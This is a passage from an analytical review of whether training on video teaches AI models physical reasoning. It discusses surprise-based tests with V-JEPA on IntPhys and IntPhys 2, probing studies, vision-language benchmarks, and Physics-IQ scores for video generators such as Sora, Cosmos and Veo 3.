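An experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* suggests this is a real problem. The researchers built a million simple scenes of coloured blocks and trained models both to generate the scenes and to answer questions about them. In each run, they removed one concept from one of the two tasks. For example, a model might learn to draw yellow objects but never see the word "yellow" in a question.

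Knowledge of colours and shapes didn't transfer at all between drawing and answering questions. For example, a model that could draw a yellow cube answered questions about yellow no better than a model that had never been trained on the concept. Learning to draw spatial relations and sizes didn't help with questions about them either, and learning to draw the right number of objects helped only slightly with questions about counting. Learning to answer questions about relations, sizes and counts did help the model draw them.

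When the researchers later added the missing concept to the questions, models that had already learned to draw it learned to answer faster. Their accuracy, averaged over the retraining, was 13 to 27 points higher than that of models new to the concept. If the same holds for physics in video, a model trained on video of a million falling objects might still be unable to answer a question about falling until further training connects what it learned from the video to the question. However, the experiment was small, with 100 questions per concept, and used still pictures of blocks, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

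Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, ran the closest test of the question with real video in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*. They took Qwen3-1.7B, a finished language model, and trained it further on seven million YouTube clips without captions to predict the features of each next patch of video. They then trained this model and a copy without the video training on the same questions about images, so the video stage was the only difference between them.

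PIQA, the written test of practical physical sense, barely moved. The model with video scored 72.17% and the copy without it 72.34%. The video improved other things:

| Test | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA, physical common sense in writing | 72.3 | 72.2 |
| Average of 14 written tests | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Average of 10 image tests | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| ChartQA, questions about charts | 43.8 | 52.0 |
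| Average of 4 video tests | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| TempCompass, the order and timing of events | 51.6 | 53.0 |

The largest gain among all the image and video tests was on charts and the smallest was on the test of timing, which is odd for a model that has been learning how the world moves. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 30% of the video training. Both results could be explained by the extra stage giving the language model more practice at using the image encoder, in which case any large supply of pictures would have done the same. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that ruling it out would take experiments with shuffled frames.

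In another comparison, however, they trained the model to predict captions instead of video features. When it predicted the caption of the current frame, its image score stayed at 48.8, no better than without the stage. When it predicted the caption of the next frame, the score rose to 53.5, almost as high as with video features. Predicting ahead seems to help, though it's not clear why. Both kinds of caption also slightly lowered the average on written tests, to 47.4, which agrees with Tong and colleagues' view that the interference with language comes from the captions.

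The rise in the written average from 48.0 to 48.9 is weak evidence that video helps. It comes largely from multi-step reasoning and arithmetic, which the final training on images had damaged in both models, though less in the model with video. On the reasoning test with the biggest gap, the two models differed by 5.5 points, but Hwang and colleagues found a difference of 11.7 points between two rounds of that final training from the same starting model.

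Their PIQA result leaves open whether video can teach physical reasoning. The frames were five seconds apart, even further than in Tong and colleagues' study, so they captured almost nothing of how objects move. The model was also a finished language model, already trained on trillions of tokens that included many household tips. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* gives evidence that models learn less from pictures introduced late in training. In its runs with a fixed budget of a trillion tokens, the longer a model trained on text alone before pictures were added, the worse it did on most picture questions. In a separate set of runs, every model got the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after its text-only start, and those with a longer start attended less to the image.

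Studies that train from scratch avoid that last problem, but none includes the test. Tong and colleagues measured language performance only by perplexity. The Meta and Oxford team included PIQA in an average of 11 language tests, and that average hardly changed when they added training on image generation. For their video run, they reported only perplexity. Hwang and colleagues describe Emu3 as a single network trained from scratch on text, images and video together, so its scores can't isolate the effect of video.

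Two other studies from 2026 train on images. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports on models trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. These models have no pretrained image encoder, which removes one of the main doubts about Tong and colleagues' design. *More Than Seeing* (2026) uses a similar approach but computes the loss only on text tokens, so the model uses images as context for predicting text but is never trained to predict the images themselves.

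So there is still no controlled evidence that video improves physical reasoning on written questions, and one weak piece of evidence that it doesn't. To settle the question, researchers could train several models from scratch on the same text, adding video at a high frame rate for one, the same frames in shuffled order for another, and a second pass over the text for a third. They could then test all the models on written questions about spills, collisions and collapsing shelves. The shuffled frames would show whether motion matters or only pictures do, and the second pass over the text would show whether video is worth its compute. A company like Meta could easily afford this experiment with models the size of Tong and colleagues'.

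## Tests of whether models notice impossible events

A model might learn a lot of physics from video that it can't put into words, and written questions would miss that knowledge. The violation-of-expectation method can test for it without language. Psychologists time how long an infant looks at possible and impossible versions of a scene, and a longer look at the impossible one suggests that the infant expected something else. With video models, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time.

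### Measuring surprise

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen. In one clip it comes out on the other side, and in the other it never does. Garrido and colleagues run a model over each clip in short windows. On IntPhys, a benchmark of simple animated scenes, a window has 16 frames and covers about two seconds. The model receives the first few frames and predicts features for the rest, which gives a surprise score:

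surprise = | predicted features − features of the frames that actually followed |

The window then moves forward two frames and the program repeats the calculation.

The two clips are identical until the ball should reappear, so the model's prediction error is the same for both up to that point. After that, a model that has kept track of the ball predicts a ball beside the screen, so its error is higher for the clip in which the ball is missing. A model that has lost track of the ball predicts an empty floor, so its error is higher for the clip in which the ball rolls back into view, and it gets the pair wrong. The program averages the error over each clip and labels the clip with the higher average as impossible. With two clips to choose from, guessing would be right half the time.

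The differences in surprise are tiny. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2 and the main model in the study, had an average surprise of about 0.56 on the possible clips that tested whether objects persist. The impossible clip in each pair scored only about 0.008 higher on average, or 1.4%. Such a small gap is still informative because anything else in the scene that is hard to predict raises both scores equally. A single clip has no matching clip to compare with, so Garrido and colleagues used its highest surprise at any moment instead of its average, which a busy scene raises whether or not anything impossible happens.

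### How V-JEPA trains

V-JEPA learns from ordinary footage, with no labels and no impossible events. Each training step goes like this:

1. The program takes a three-second clip of 16 frames and cuts it into patches that are 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep. That makes 14 × 14 × 8, or 1,568 patches.
2. It hides several large rectangles of the picture. Eight of them cover about 15% of the picture each and two cover about 70% each, with some overlap, and each stays in the same place for the whole clip.
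3. The predictor, a smaller network than the encoder, estimates the features of the hidden patches, and the loss compares its estimates with the features from the encoder's second copy.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the loss, then moves the second copy slightly toward the encoder:

new copy = α × old copy + (1 − α) × encoder

Here α is a number just below 1, so the targets change slowly.

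A rectangle of the frame stays hidden for the whole clip, so the model can't fill it in by copying from the previous frame. If a ball rolls into the hidden area, the best prediction depends on where the ball was heading. Each model trained on 3,072 clips at a time for 90,000 steps, or about 26 years of footage, counting repeats.

V-JEPA was not trained specifically to predict the future, although the surprise test requires it. When Garrido and colleagues also hid the last quarter of each training clip, which should have prepared the model better for the test, scores on IntPhys fell slightly. Hiding a random 90% of the patches instead of rectangles lowered scores by only about five points. Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting features matters more than the choice of what to hide.

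### What V-JEPA noticed

V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys. It scored 66% on GRASP, which also uses simulated scenes but tests more properties, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, and two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks.

The average scores hide large differences between properties. These are the clearest results for a smaller V-JEPA trained only on instructional videos, averaged over five training runs, as percentages of pairs:

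| What the clips test | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects persist | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Hidden objects persist | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Hidden objects persist | InfLevel | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Objects follow continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Objects pushed off a platform fall | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
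| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Objects don't change course by themselves | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

On GRASP, V-JEPA showed no clear gain over untrained networks in noticing when one solid object passed through another, or when an object stayed still after another hit it. So it learned that things continue to exist and that they fall, but little about how they affect each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or the frame rate too low. V-JEPA trained at 5.33 frames per second, so a cup's fall from a table would last about two frames.

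V-JEPA's failures on the gravity and solidity tests in InfLevel are less informative, because it processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. The tests first show whether a cup has a bottom, for example, and only later show something being dropped into it. By then, the earlier footage is no longer in the model's input.

On IntPhys's private test set, the largest V-JEPA got less than 0.3% of video pairs wrong, while people recruited online had error rates between 12.5% and 30%, depending on the physical property tested. But people score 96% on a harder successor to IntPhys, so their errors on IntPhys probably come from confusing graphics or careless viewing.

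When V-JEPA had to judge clips one at a time, its error rate rose to between 19% and 30%. Hidden events caused most of the errors. In tests of object permanence, the error rate was 8% when the impossible event happened in plain view and 28% when it happened behind a screen. An object that vanishes in plain view breaks the smooth flow of the video, so a model could detect it without having learned that hidden objects still exist.

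### How much video this takes

V-JEPA was best at noticing impossible events when it trained on instructional videos, such as cooking tutorials. It was above chance after training on clips of activities such as basketball, and close to chance after training on short clips of people throwing or uncovering things. The instructional set was also much larger, with 15 years of footage compared with three months for the other two combined.

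To separate the effect of dataset size from that of content, Garrido and colleagues trained models on ever smaller samples of the instructional videos with the same total compute. With 0.1% of the videos, or 128 hours, V-JEPA still scored over 70% on every IntPhys property. The model went through those videos about 2,000 times, far more than any language model can usefully repeat its text. Repetition may remain useful for V-JEPA because each pass hides different parts of the picture, much as a diffusion language model hides different words.

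Keeping whole videos worked better than keeping a short piece from the middle of every video. A model with only 115 million parameters scored over 85%, though larger ones tended to do better.

These results weaken the case for collecting enormous amounts of video to teach this kind of physics. If a model can learn from 128 hours of video that objects persist, collecting a million more hours is worthwhile only if the model learns something harder from them, and IntPhys is too easy to test for that.

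### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is Meta's successor to IntPhys, with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Its 1,416 clips, each about ten seconds long, test whether models understand that objects persist, keep their form, move continuously and cannot pass through one another.

Every scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or keeps going straight. The two impossible versions are those where the ball goes straight despite the brick or changes course without one. Each motion is therefore possible in one version and impossible in another, so a model can't succeed just by preferring balls that go straight.

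The figures below are the percentage correct on each benchmark. Bordes and colleagues withheld the answers for the last column so that developers can't train on them.

| Tested on | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
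| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | not tested | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA's score fell sharply, from 98% to 54%, and even the best model barely beat guessing. V-JEPA 2's 56.4% on the last set means it got 97 of 172 pairs right, and random guessing would score at least that high about one time in twenty. The scores on the main set are also inflated, because Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for most models and reported the best. The video models had the easier task of comparing two clips, while people and vision-language models judged each clip alone.

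The results in the IntPhys column are a problem for Garrido and colleagues' explanation of V-JEPA's success. Cosmos, a video generator trained to reconstruct the picture, scored 85%, so predicting abstract features isn't the only way to pass that test. V-JEPA 2 also did worse than V-JEPA, despite training on far more footage.

Limited memory may explain much of the drop on IntPhys 2. The video models process only a few frames at a time, often 16. If the frames are close together, they no longer include the moment the object disappeared from view. If they are far apart, the motion becomes too jerky to predict. A model could have learned that hidden objects persist and still fail because it can't keep track of one long enough.

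That possibility makes it hard to interpret a test of whether children's own experience would be better training data. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. The model that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of instructional video scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on 1.73 million hours, scored 52%. (Bordes and colleagues got 57.5% from V-JEPA 2, so choices about how to run the test matter more than a 13,000-fold difference in footage.)

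Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough. They suggest adding records of how the child moves, because children may learn physics partly by comparing what they do with what they see. That is plausible, but their experiment can't show whether the problem is poor data or a model with too little memory for the test. If the memory is too short, the model would score near 50% even with perfect training data.

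When plotted frame by frame, the models' surprise was nearly the same for possible and impossible clips, even for pairs the models got right. Averaging surprise over a ten-second clip can easily obscure the moment when the impossible event happens.

### Looking inside the models

A model may contain information that its surprise score doesn't reveal. Researchers look for it with probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal features while the model's weights stay fixed. A video model processes its input in layers, so probing each layer shows where the information becomes easy to read.

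Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained probes to separate possible from impossible clips in the original IntPhys. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was near 50% in the first layers and rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the model. It peaked in the middle layers and declined toward the output. The pattern held for three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and for the largest VideoMAEv2, which had done poorly on the surprise test. VideoMAEv2 apparently represents the difference between possible and impossible clips, but measuring its errors in pixels doesn't reveal it.

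Joseph and colleagues also tested whether V-JEPA 2 works like the physics engine in a video game, which stores each object's position and velocity and calculates everything else from them. They made simple videos of a rolling ball and looked for its speed, direction and acceleration in the model's layers. Probes could read speed and acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read direction only from about a third of the way through, the same depth at which they could begin to tell possible clips from impossible ones.

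V-JEPA 2 spread information about direction of motion across 40 to 50 independent components of its features. Altering one component barely changed the direction that a probe read from the features, leaving it more than 80 degrees from the target. Altering all of them brought it within half a degree. The components that separated possible from impossible clips overlapped with the direction components no more than random ones would. The model therefore seems to represent direction and possibility separately, whereas a physics engine would use the same velocity to move the ball and to judge whether its path was possible.

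In another experiment, they weakened the connections between patches close together in time, but only in the layers where direction first becomes readable. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, which is close to guessing. A probe could still read the ball's direction fairly well, and recognition of objects in still images dropped only from 33.7% to 30.3%. So knowing the ball's direction isn't enough to tell possible clips from impossible ones; the model also has to compare nearby moments.

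The sharp transition may not be specific to physics. Probes that detected shuffled frames improved at the same depth, while probes that counted objects did not, so the model may simply begin to relate events over time at these layers. The transition also does not appear in every study. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* finds it in large networks, but in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), the best layer scored 70.1% and the first layer 69.8%. That paper describes its result as consistent with a peak a third of the way through the network, but the 0.3-point difference between the two layers is far smaller than the margin of error.

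Distributed information can still be real knowledge. Joseph and colleagues point out that neurons in the primate visual system represent direction in a similarly distributed way. But if a model handles each physical task separately, there is less reason to expect that what it learns from one will help with another.

### Do training methods or frame order matter?

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) probed V-JEPA models, which are trained to predict features; VideoMAE models, which are trained to fill in missing pixels; and LTX-Video, a video diffusion model. It used two tests. In IntPhys 2, a scene counted as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones, so guessing would succeed one time in six. In Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), two nearly identical clips need opposite answers, so guessing gets both right a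 quarter of the time.

These are the results for the most powerful type of probe, which can compare features from different moments:

| Model | IntPhys 2, scenes correct | MVP, pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 64.7% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 73.9% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 58.8% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 48.4% | 83.0% |

All of these results are far better than guessing, including on the benchmark where surprise scores had been close to useless. But the probes were trained on 604 labelled clips from IntPhys 2, while the surprise test requires no training on impossible events. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from what the probes learned rather than from the video models. Linear probes, which can learn less on their own, got only 48% of MVP pairs right with V-JEPA and 36% with VideoMAE.

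The ranking on IntPhys 2 isn't reliable enough to show which training method is best. The test had only 51 scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score varied by almost 12 points between runs. In an earlier version of the study, VideoMAE scored 58.8% and VideoMAEv2 15.7%. Punzo and colleagues concluded in that version that the V-JEPA models were best overall, but they dropped the conclusion when they revised the study. LTX-Video came last on both benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt that learning to generate video is the best way to learn how the physical world behaves, though the models also differed in training data.

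The earlier version also tested the models on altered clips. On MVP, shuffling the frames cut the scores of one type of probe by 39% to 61%, and replacing the clip with a single repeated frame cut them by at least 86%, so these models were using information from several moments. But on IntPhys 2, shuffling made no difference to V-JEPA's score with the most powerful probe.

Punzo and colleagues conclude from this that the probe relied on appearance instead of following the event. That may be too harsh, because some impossible events are visible whatever order the frames are in. If an object is a cube in half the frames and a cone in the other half, the change is impossible whichever shape came first. A ball passing through a wall is a better test of whether the probe follows the event, because the frames before and after may each look normal.

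### What vision-language models miss

Garrido and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, which of two clips was impossible. Qwen2-VL often gave each answer a probability close to 50%. In 10% to 15% of cases, Gemini replied with something like "both are plausible", which counted as an error.

PhysBench, a 2025 benchmark by Chow and colleagues, tests such models on a much larger scale, with 10,002 items. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench-U* (2026) uses fewer clips but takes a stricter approach. It argues that a yes-or-no answer can be right by luck, and that earlier benchmarks don't require a model to show what it noticed. Reka develops AI models, so it has an interest in showing that its competitors' models have this weakness. It also designed the test and ran all the published evaluations.

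The benchmark has 1,300 simulated videos of 120 frames each. In 600 of them an object does something impossible, such as vanishing, hovering or passing through another object. Another 600 show the same scenes without the impossible event, and the rest show objects that pass behind something and reappear normally. A model gets credit only if it identifies the kind of violation, the object and the frames. The score is:

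F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

A model that correctly described 300 of the 600 violations, missed the other 300 and raised 100 false alarms would score 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60.1%, and the lowest score was 14%. Developers have released newer models since.

Models can easily miss an impossible event, such as a sudden disappearance, partly because they don't process every frame. Reka printed a random number on each frame of a video and asked models to read the numbers back. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 72% of them right and Qwen3.5-plus got none, but both got all of them right when they received the frames as separate pictures. When the numbers were consecutive, Gemini's score on the video rose to 100%, which suggests it was filling in the ones it had missed.

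Sparse sampling can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5.5 received individual frames and scored only 60.1%. Bordes and colleagues tested models on IntPhys 2 with between 10 and 120 frames, and most did worse as frames were added.

The models also have trouble locating objects. When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, they often answered that it had left the scene, even if it had been standing still. Reka then supplied each object's position in every frame as text. On videos where an object suddenly moves without a cause, this raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, by 141%. Other models also improved a lot, and Reka reports the same effect for other kinds of violation.

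This is good evidence that poor perception accounts for many of the failures. A model that can spot the violation in a list of coordinates doesn't lack the relevant rule, which it may well have learned from text. The rule is easy to apply, though, since it takes little physics to notice that an object has started to move when its coordinates change after staying the same for 14 frames. Low scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that text can't teach physics. Models may instead need better vision, which video could improve whether or not it teaches them any physical laws.

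### Whether surprise is understanding

Prediction error is a fair measure of what a model expects, and V-JEPA's expectations about simple scenes were often right, although nobody had trained it to detect impossible events. If understanding means having expectations that fit how objects behave, V-JEPA has some understanding. It learned those expectations from video alone, which is probably the best evidence that video can teach physical regularities without text.

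But people usually mean more than that by understanding. Someone who understands that a hidden ball still exists can say where it is, reach for it, and expect the same of a hidden shoe in bad light. V-JEPA's predictions became unreliable when the scenes were more realistic and objects stayed hidden for longer. A surprise score also can't distinguish a model that represents the ball as a lasting object from one that has learned that pictures like these usually end with a ball on the right. Psychologists have a similar problem with infants, who may look longer at a scene just because they like how it looks. Psychologists try to reduce this problem by familiarising the infants with the scenes first.

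A poor surprise score does not prove that a model knows nothing useful. V-JEPA 2 scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, yet Assran and colleagues used its encoder to plan the movements of a robot arm. That task required predicting the next moment far more than remembering hidden objects.

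## Tests of whether generated video obeys physics

OpenAI claimed in 2024 that scaling up video generators like Sora could lead to simulators of the physical world. A simulator has to show what happens next, which requires more than noticing impossible events.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues describe the dispute over such claims in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* Supporters argue that predicting the next frame forces a model to learn physics, because it can't place a thrown ball correctly without some grasp of how balls move. Sceptics reply that a model can make realistic video by copying common patterns from its training footage. They add that a model that only watches can't tell causes from coincidences, because it can't intervene. This last point is weaker than it sounds, since a lot of footage shows people intervening, such as someone pushing a cup, and what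 happens as a result. Copying is the more serious worry. A model that copies would make realistic video of familiar scenes but get the physics wrong in unfamiliar ones, so a good test needs unfamiliar scenes.

### Filming the right answer

Motamed and colleagues set up 66 physical experiments for their benchmark, Physics-IQ. They filmed each experiment twice with three fixed cameras, which gave 396 eight-second clips. Some scenes are deliberately odd, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of that segment if it can't take video as input, and generates the next five seconds. In the domino clip, the first segment ends after the first domino has tipped but before it touches the second. Most models also receive a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome.

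A program then marks the areas of movement in the real and generated clips and measures how well they overlap:

overlap = area that moves in both clips ÷ area that moves in either clip

It calculates this for where things move, for where and when they move, and for where and how much they move. It also measures the average squared difference between the pixels. Real experiments never repeat exactly, so two takes of the same one have an overlap of only 0.678 for location and 0.535 for location and timing. Motamed and colleagues define that level of agreement as 100%. For the generator Runway Gen 3, the calculation is roughly:

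score ≈ (0.201/0.678 + 0.115/0.535 + 0.116/0.577) ÷ 3 − (0.015 − 0.002) ≈ 22%

The published score is 22.8%. Of the eight models tested, a version of Google's VideoPoet that takes in video scored highest, at 29.5%, and Sora scored lowest, at 10.0%. When five doctoral students compared real clips with generated ones, they judged the generated clip more plausible in only 3 of 200 comparisons.

Of the experiments, 38 test solid mechanics, 15 fluids, 8 optics, 3 heat and 2 magnetism. Two are far too few to show how well models handle magnetism. No model came close to the real takes in any field. The project's web page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, reports that models tended to do better on fluids than on solid mechanics. That may partly reflect the scoring, because a splash in about the right place overlaps with the real splash whatever its exact shape, while a ball that rolls the wrong way barely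 overlaps with the real ball.

### Does realism predict accuracy?

To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated clips and asked which was generated. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and between 75% and 87% of the time for the other models. Sora's videos were therefore the most convincing, although they were the least physically accurate. Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and physics score was −0.46, which was not statistically significant.

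The negative correlation between realism and physical accuracy is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, though people often cite it as proof. With only eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant. This one is negative only because of Sora, and among the other seven models it is about +0.2. Sora lost points partly because it kept cutting to new camera angles after the prompt had asked for a fixed camera, which isn't a physics error. The results do show that a realistic video can be physically wrong. In one video from Runway's model, a burning match is lowered into water, and a candle appears from nowhere and lights.

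### What newer models score

Scores on the original benchmark rose quickly. Ecosyste.ms' *Physics-IQ*, a copy of the project's public page, lists a score of 56.0% in April 2025 for the generator MAGI-1, which was given three seconds of video to start from. The same model scored 30.2% when given a single picture, which can't show, for example, how fast a ball is rolling. Scores therefore mean little without knowing what the model received.

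The benchmark had faults of its own. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked its 198 test clips and found unclear descriptions for 69 of them and irrelevant movement in 59. Some descriptions were simply false. They corrected these, removed the irrelevant movement from the scoring, and scored each clip separately:

clip score = ¼ × (three overlap ratios + error between real takes ÷ model's error)

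Each ratio compares the model with the second real take and can't exceed 1. Scores from this formula can't be compared with the older ones.

Their tests of Sora 2 show that a score can depend heavily on things other than physics. The model scored 42.8% on the original benchmark in October 2025, but only 12.7% with the same prompts in April 2026. Better prompts doubled the later score to 25.3%, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. It is unlikely that the model's grasp of physics changed this much in six months, or that better prompts improved it.

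*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) collects the most recent results on the corrected benchmark, several of them from its own runs:

| Model | Starting from one picture | Starting from video |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano with Physical Registry | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | not reported |
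| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | not reported |
| MAGI-1 | 30.2 | 48.4 |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | 26.5 | not reported |

Even the best of these models is less than halfway to the agreement between two real takes. That score isn't the share of physics the model gets right, because it also penalizes physically possible events that differ from the film. If a pencil balanced on its point falls to the left in the film and to the right in the generated clip, the model loses most of the points, though both falls are possible. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In one of their examples, the real clip shows a rubber duck sitting on a table. A generator had a hand reach in and touch the duck, which scores badly even though it breaks no physical law.

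Models score much higher on benchmarks that rate whether a clip looks physically acceptable without comparing it with real footage. Cosmos 3 Nano scores 4.50 out of 5 for physical adherence on WorldModelBench, but 30 out of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified with the simpler prompts. Avoiding visible violations of physics is much easier than predicting what will happen. A robot that relies on a model needs accurate predictions, so the Physics-IQ Verified score is more relevant to the claim that video generators are simulators.

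Scores here also depend on the prompts. The 37.3 in the table comes from a run that used descriptions Claude Opus 5 had expanded into the format recommended by NVIDIA, the developer of Cosmos. With the simpler prompts, the same video model scored 7 points lower. The run with expanded prompts also had its own generation settings, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference, but some of the physical knowledge behind the higher score may have come from Claude.

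### Learning a law or copying the nearest case

Physics-IQ can't show why a model succeeds, because nobody outside the company knows what footage a commercial generator trained on. A controlled experiment can show this, and Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran one in *How far is video generation from world model*. They trained video diffusion models from scratch on simulated clips of simple shapes that moved at a constant speed, collided or flew in an arc. Each model received the first few frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then measured how far the objects' motion in the generated clips differed from the correct motion.

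When the sizes and speeds were within the range covered in training, the models were almost perfect, and more data and larger models reduced the remaining error. Outside that range, errors were about ten times larger, and neither more data nor larger models fixed them. A model that had learned that an undisturbed object keeps its speed would have accurately predicted the motion of a slightly faster ball.

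Kang and colleagues concluded that the models copied the most similar training case. For example, a model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. They then tested which attributes determined similarity by putting them in conflict. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. Across such tests, colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape.

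That order makes sense for a model that learns to match pictures. A ball covers 79% of the smallest square that encloses it, so swapping one for the other leaves most of the pixels unchanged, while changing the colour alters all of them. For physics the order is close to the worst possible, because it puts colour, which has no effect on how a ball moves, ahead of speed, which does.

The same study also tested scenes that combined several kinds of familiar object in new ways. The share of generated clips with obvious physical errors fell from 67% to 10% when the number of scene types in training rose from 6 to 60. Much of everyday life consists of familiar objects in new combinations, so a generator trained on varied data could become very useful without learning any general law. It would still be unreliable for anything outside the range of its training data, such as a new material or a cup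 falling on the Moon.

Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was not enough for video models to learn physical laws. Motamed and colleagues cite the study as a sign that models can acquire these laws with enough data, which overstates the result. However, the models in the study were small and trained on simplified scenes, so a model trained on the whole internet might behave differently.

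Results from larger models are inconclusive, but they give little reason to expect that size alone will solve the problem. Cosmos 3 Super has 64 billion parameters, four times as many as Nano. It scores 5.4 points higher than Nano when given a picture, but only 1.6 points higher when given video.

Familiar scenes seem to help more. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* further trains Cosmos v2.5, a model with 2 billion parameters, on centre-camera footage of the 66 Physics-IQ experiments, then tests it on the same experiments from the left and right cameras. Starting from a picture, the model scored 41.3, compared with 30.7 on the full benchmark without this training. The gain could come from copying the nearest training case or from learning that the camera never moves in these clips. Even after training on the same events, the model still scored far below 100.

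### The case for Veo 3

Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind worked on both the Physics-IQ benchmark and the best-known case for video generators, the study of Veo 3 by Wiedemer and colleagues. They see Veo as an early version of a single system that can do many visual tasks from an instruction, as language models came to do with language tasks.

The study covers 18,384 generated videos. Its physics examples are the short demonstrations of buoyancy, air resistance and similar effects. Wiedemer and colleagues measured performance more carefully on seven other tasks, and Veo 3 did far better than its predecessor, Veo 2, announced about five months earlier. In one task, the models had to move a red circle to a green one through a 5-by-5 maze without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of these mazes within ten attempts, and Veo 2 solved 14%. When asked to line up the animals in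 a picture, Veo 3 produced the right number of animals up to 93% of the time within ten attempts.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance. If every maze were equally hard, a success rate of only 14% per attempt would be enough to solve 78% of them:

1 − (1 − 0.14)^10 ≈ 0.78

The true rate per attempt is probably higher, because some mazes are easier and extra attempts are wasted on the easier ones. But a system that needs several attempts also needs a way to check them. A program can easily check whether a circle crossed a wall, while checking whether a shelf would collapse requires the physical knowledge that the generator was supposed to provide.

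Veo 3 also failed in ways that more attempts may not fix. When it had to complete a pattern by reflecting or rotating an object, it did worse than guessing, which suggests a consistent bias. It also failed to show how to fold laundry or to plan how to get a sofa through a small door. These failures matter more for physics than the maze results do, because a maze requires only a legal path through a picture in which nothing has weight or momentum.

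None of the seven measured tasks tests physics, which Wiedemer and colleagues say other benchmarks already cover. Their study therefore supports a claim about broad visual ability much better than a claim about physical laws.

Later work has widened the range of tasks. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) introduces a visual reasoning benchmark for video generators, and Rädsch and colleagues mention a 2026 collection of over 10 million synthetic clips from 200 tasks, many of them physical. More tasks make it harder for a model to succeed by luck. But when the clips are synthetic, a failure may only mean that the model was trained on little computer-generated video.

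### Knowing more than the video shows

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their results are a lower limit on what Veo 3 can do, because a different prompt might bring out an ability that the first one didn't. Their tests support this. When Veo had to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and by 64 for random patterns, so a poor result under one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

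A bad prompt can reasonably explain some failures, but if researchers count successes as evidence of an ability and blame every failure on the prompt, no result can count against the model. Claims about hidden knowledge therefore need evidence from outside the generated video.

Punzo and colleagues trained probes on the internal features of the generator LTX-Video, and these probes could often separate possible from impossible clips. A generator can have such information and still not use it, because training barely penalizes a small error in a ball's path.

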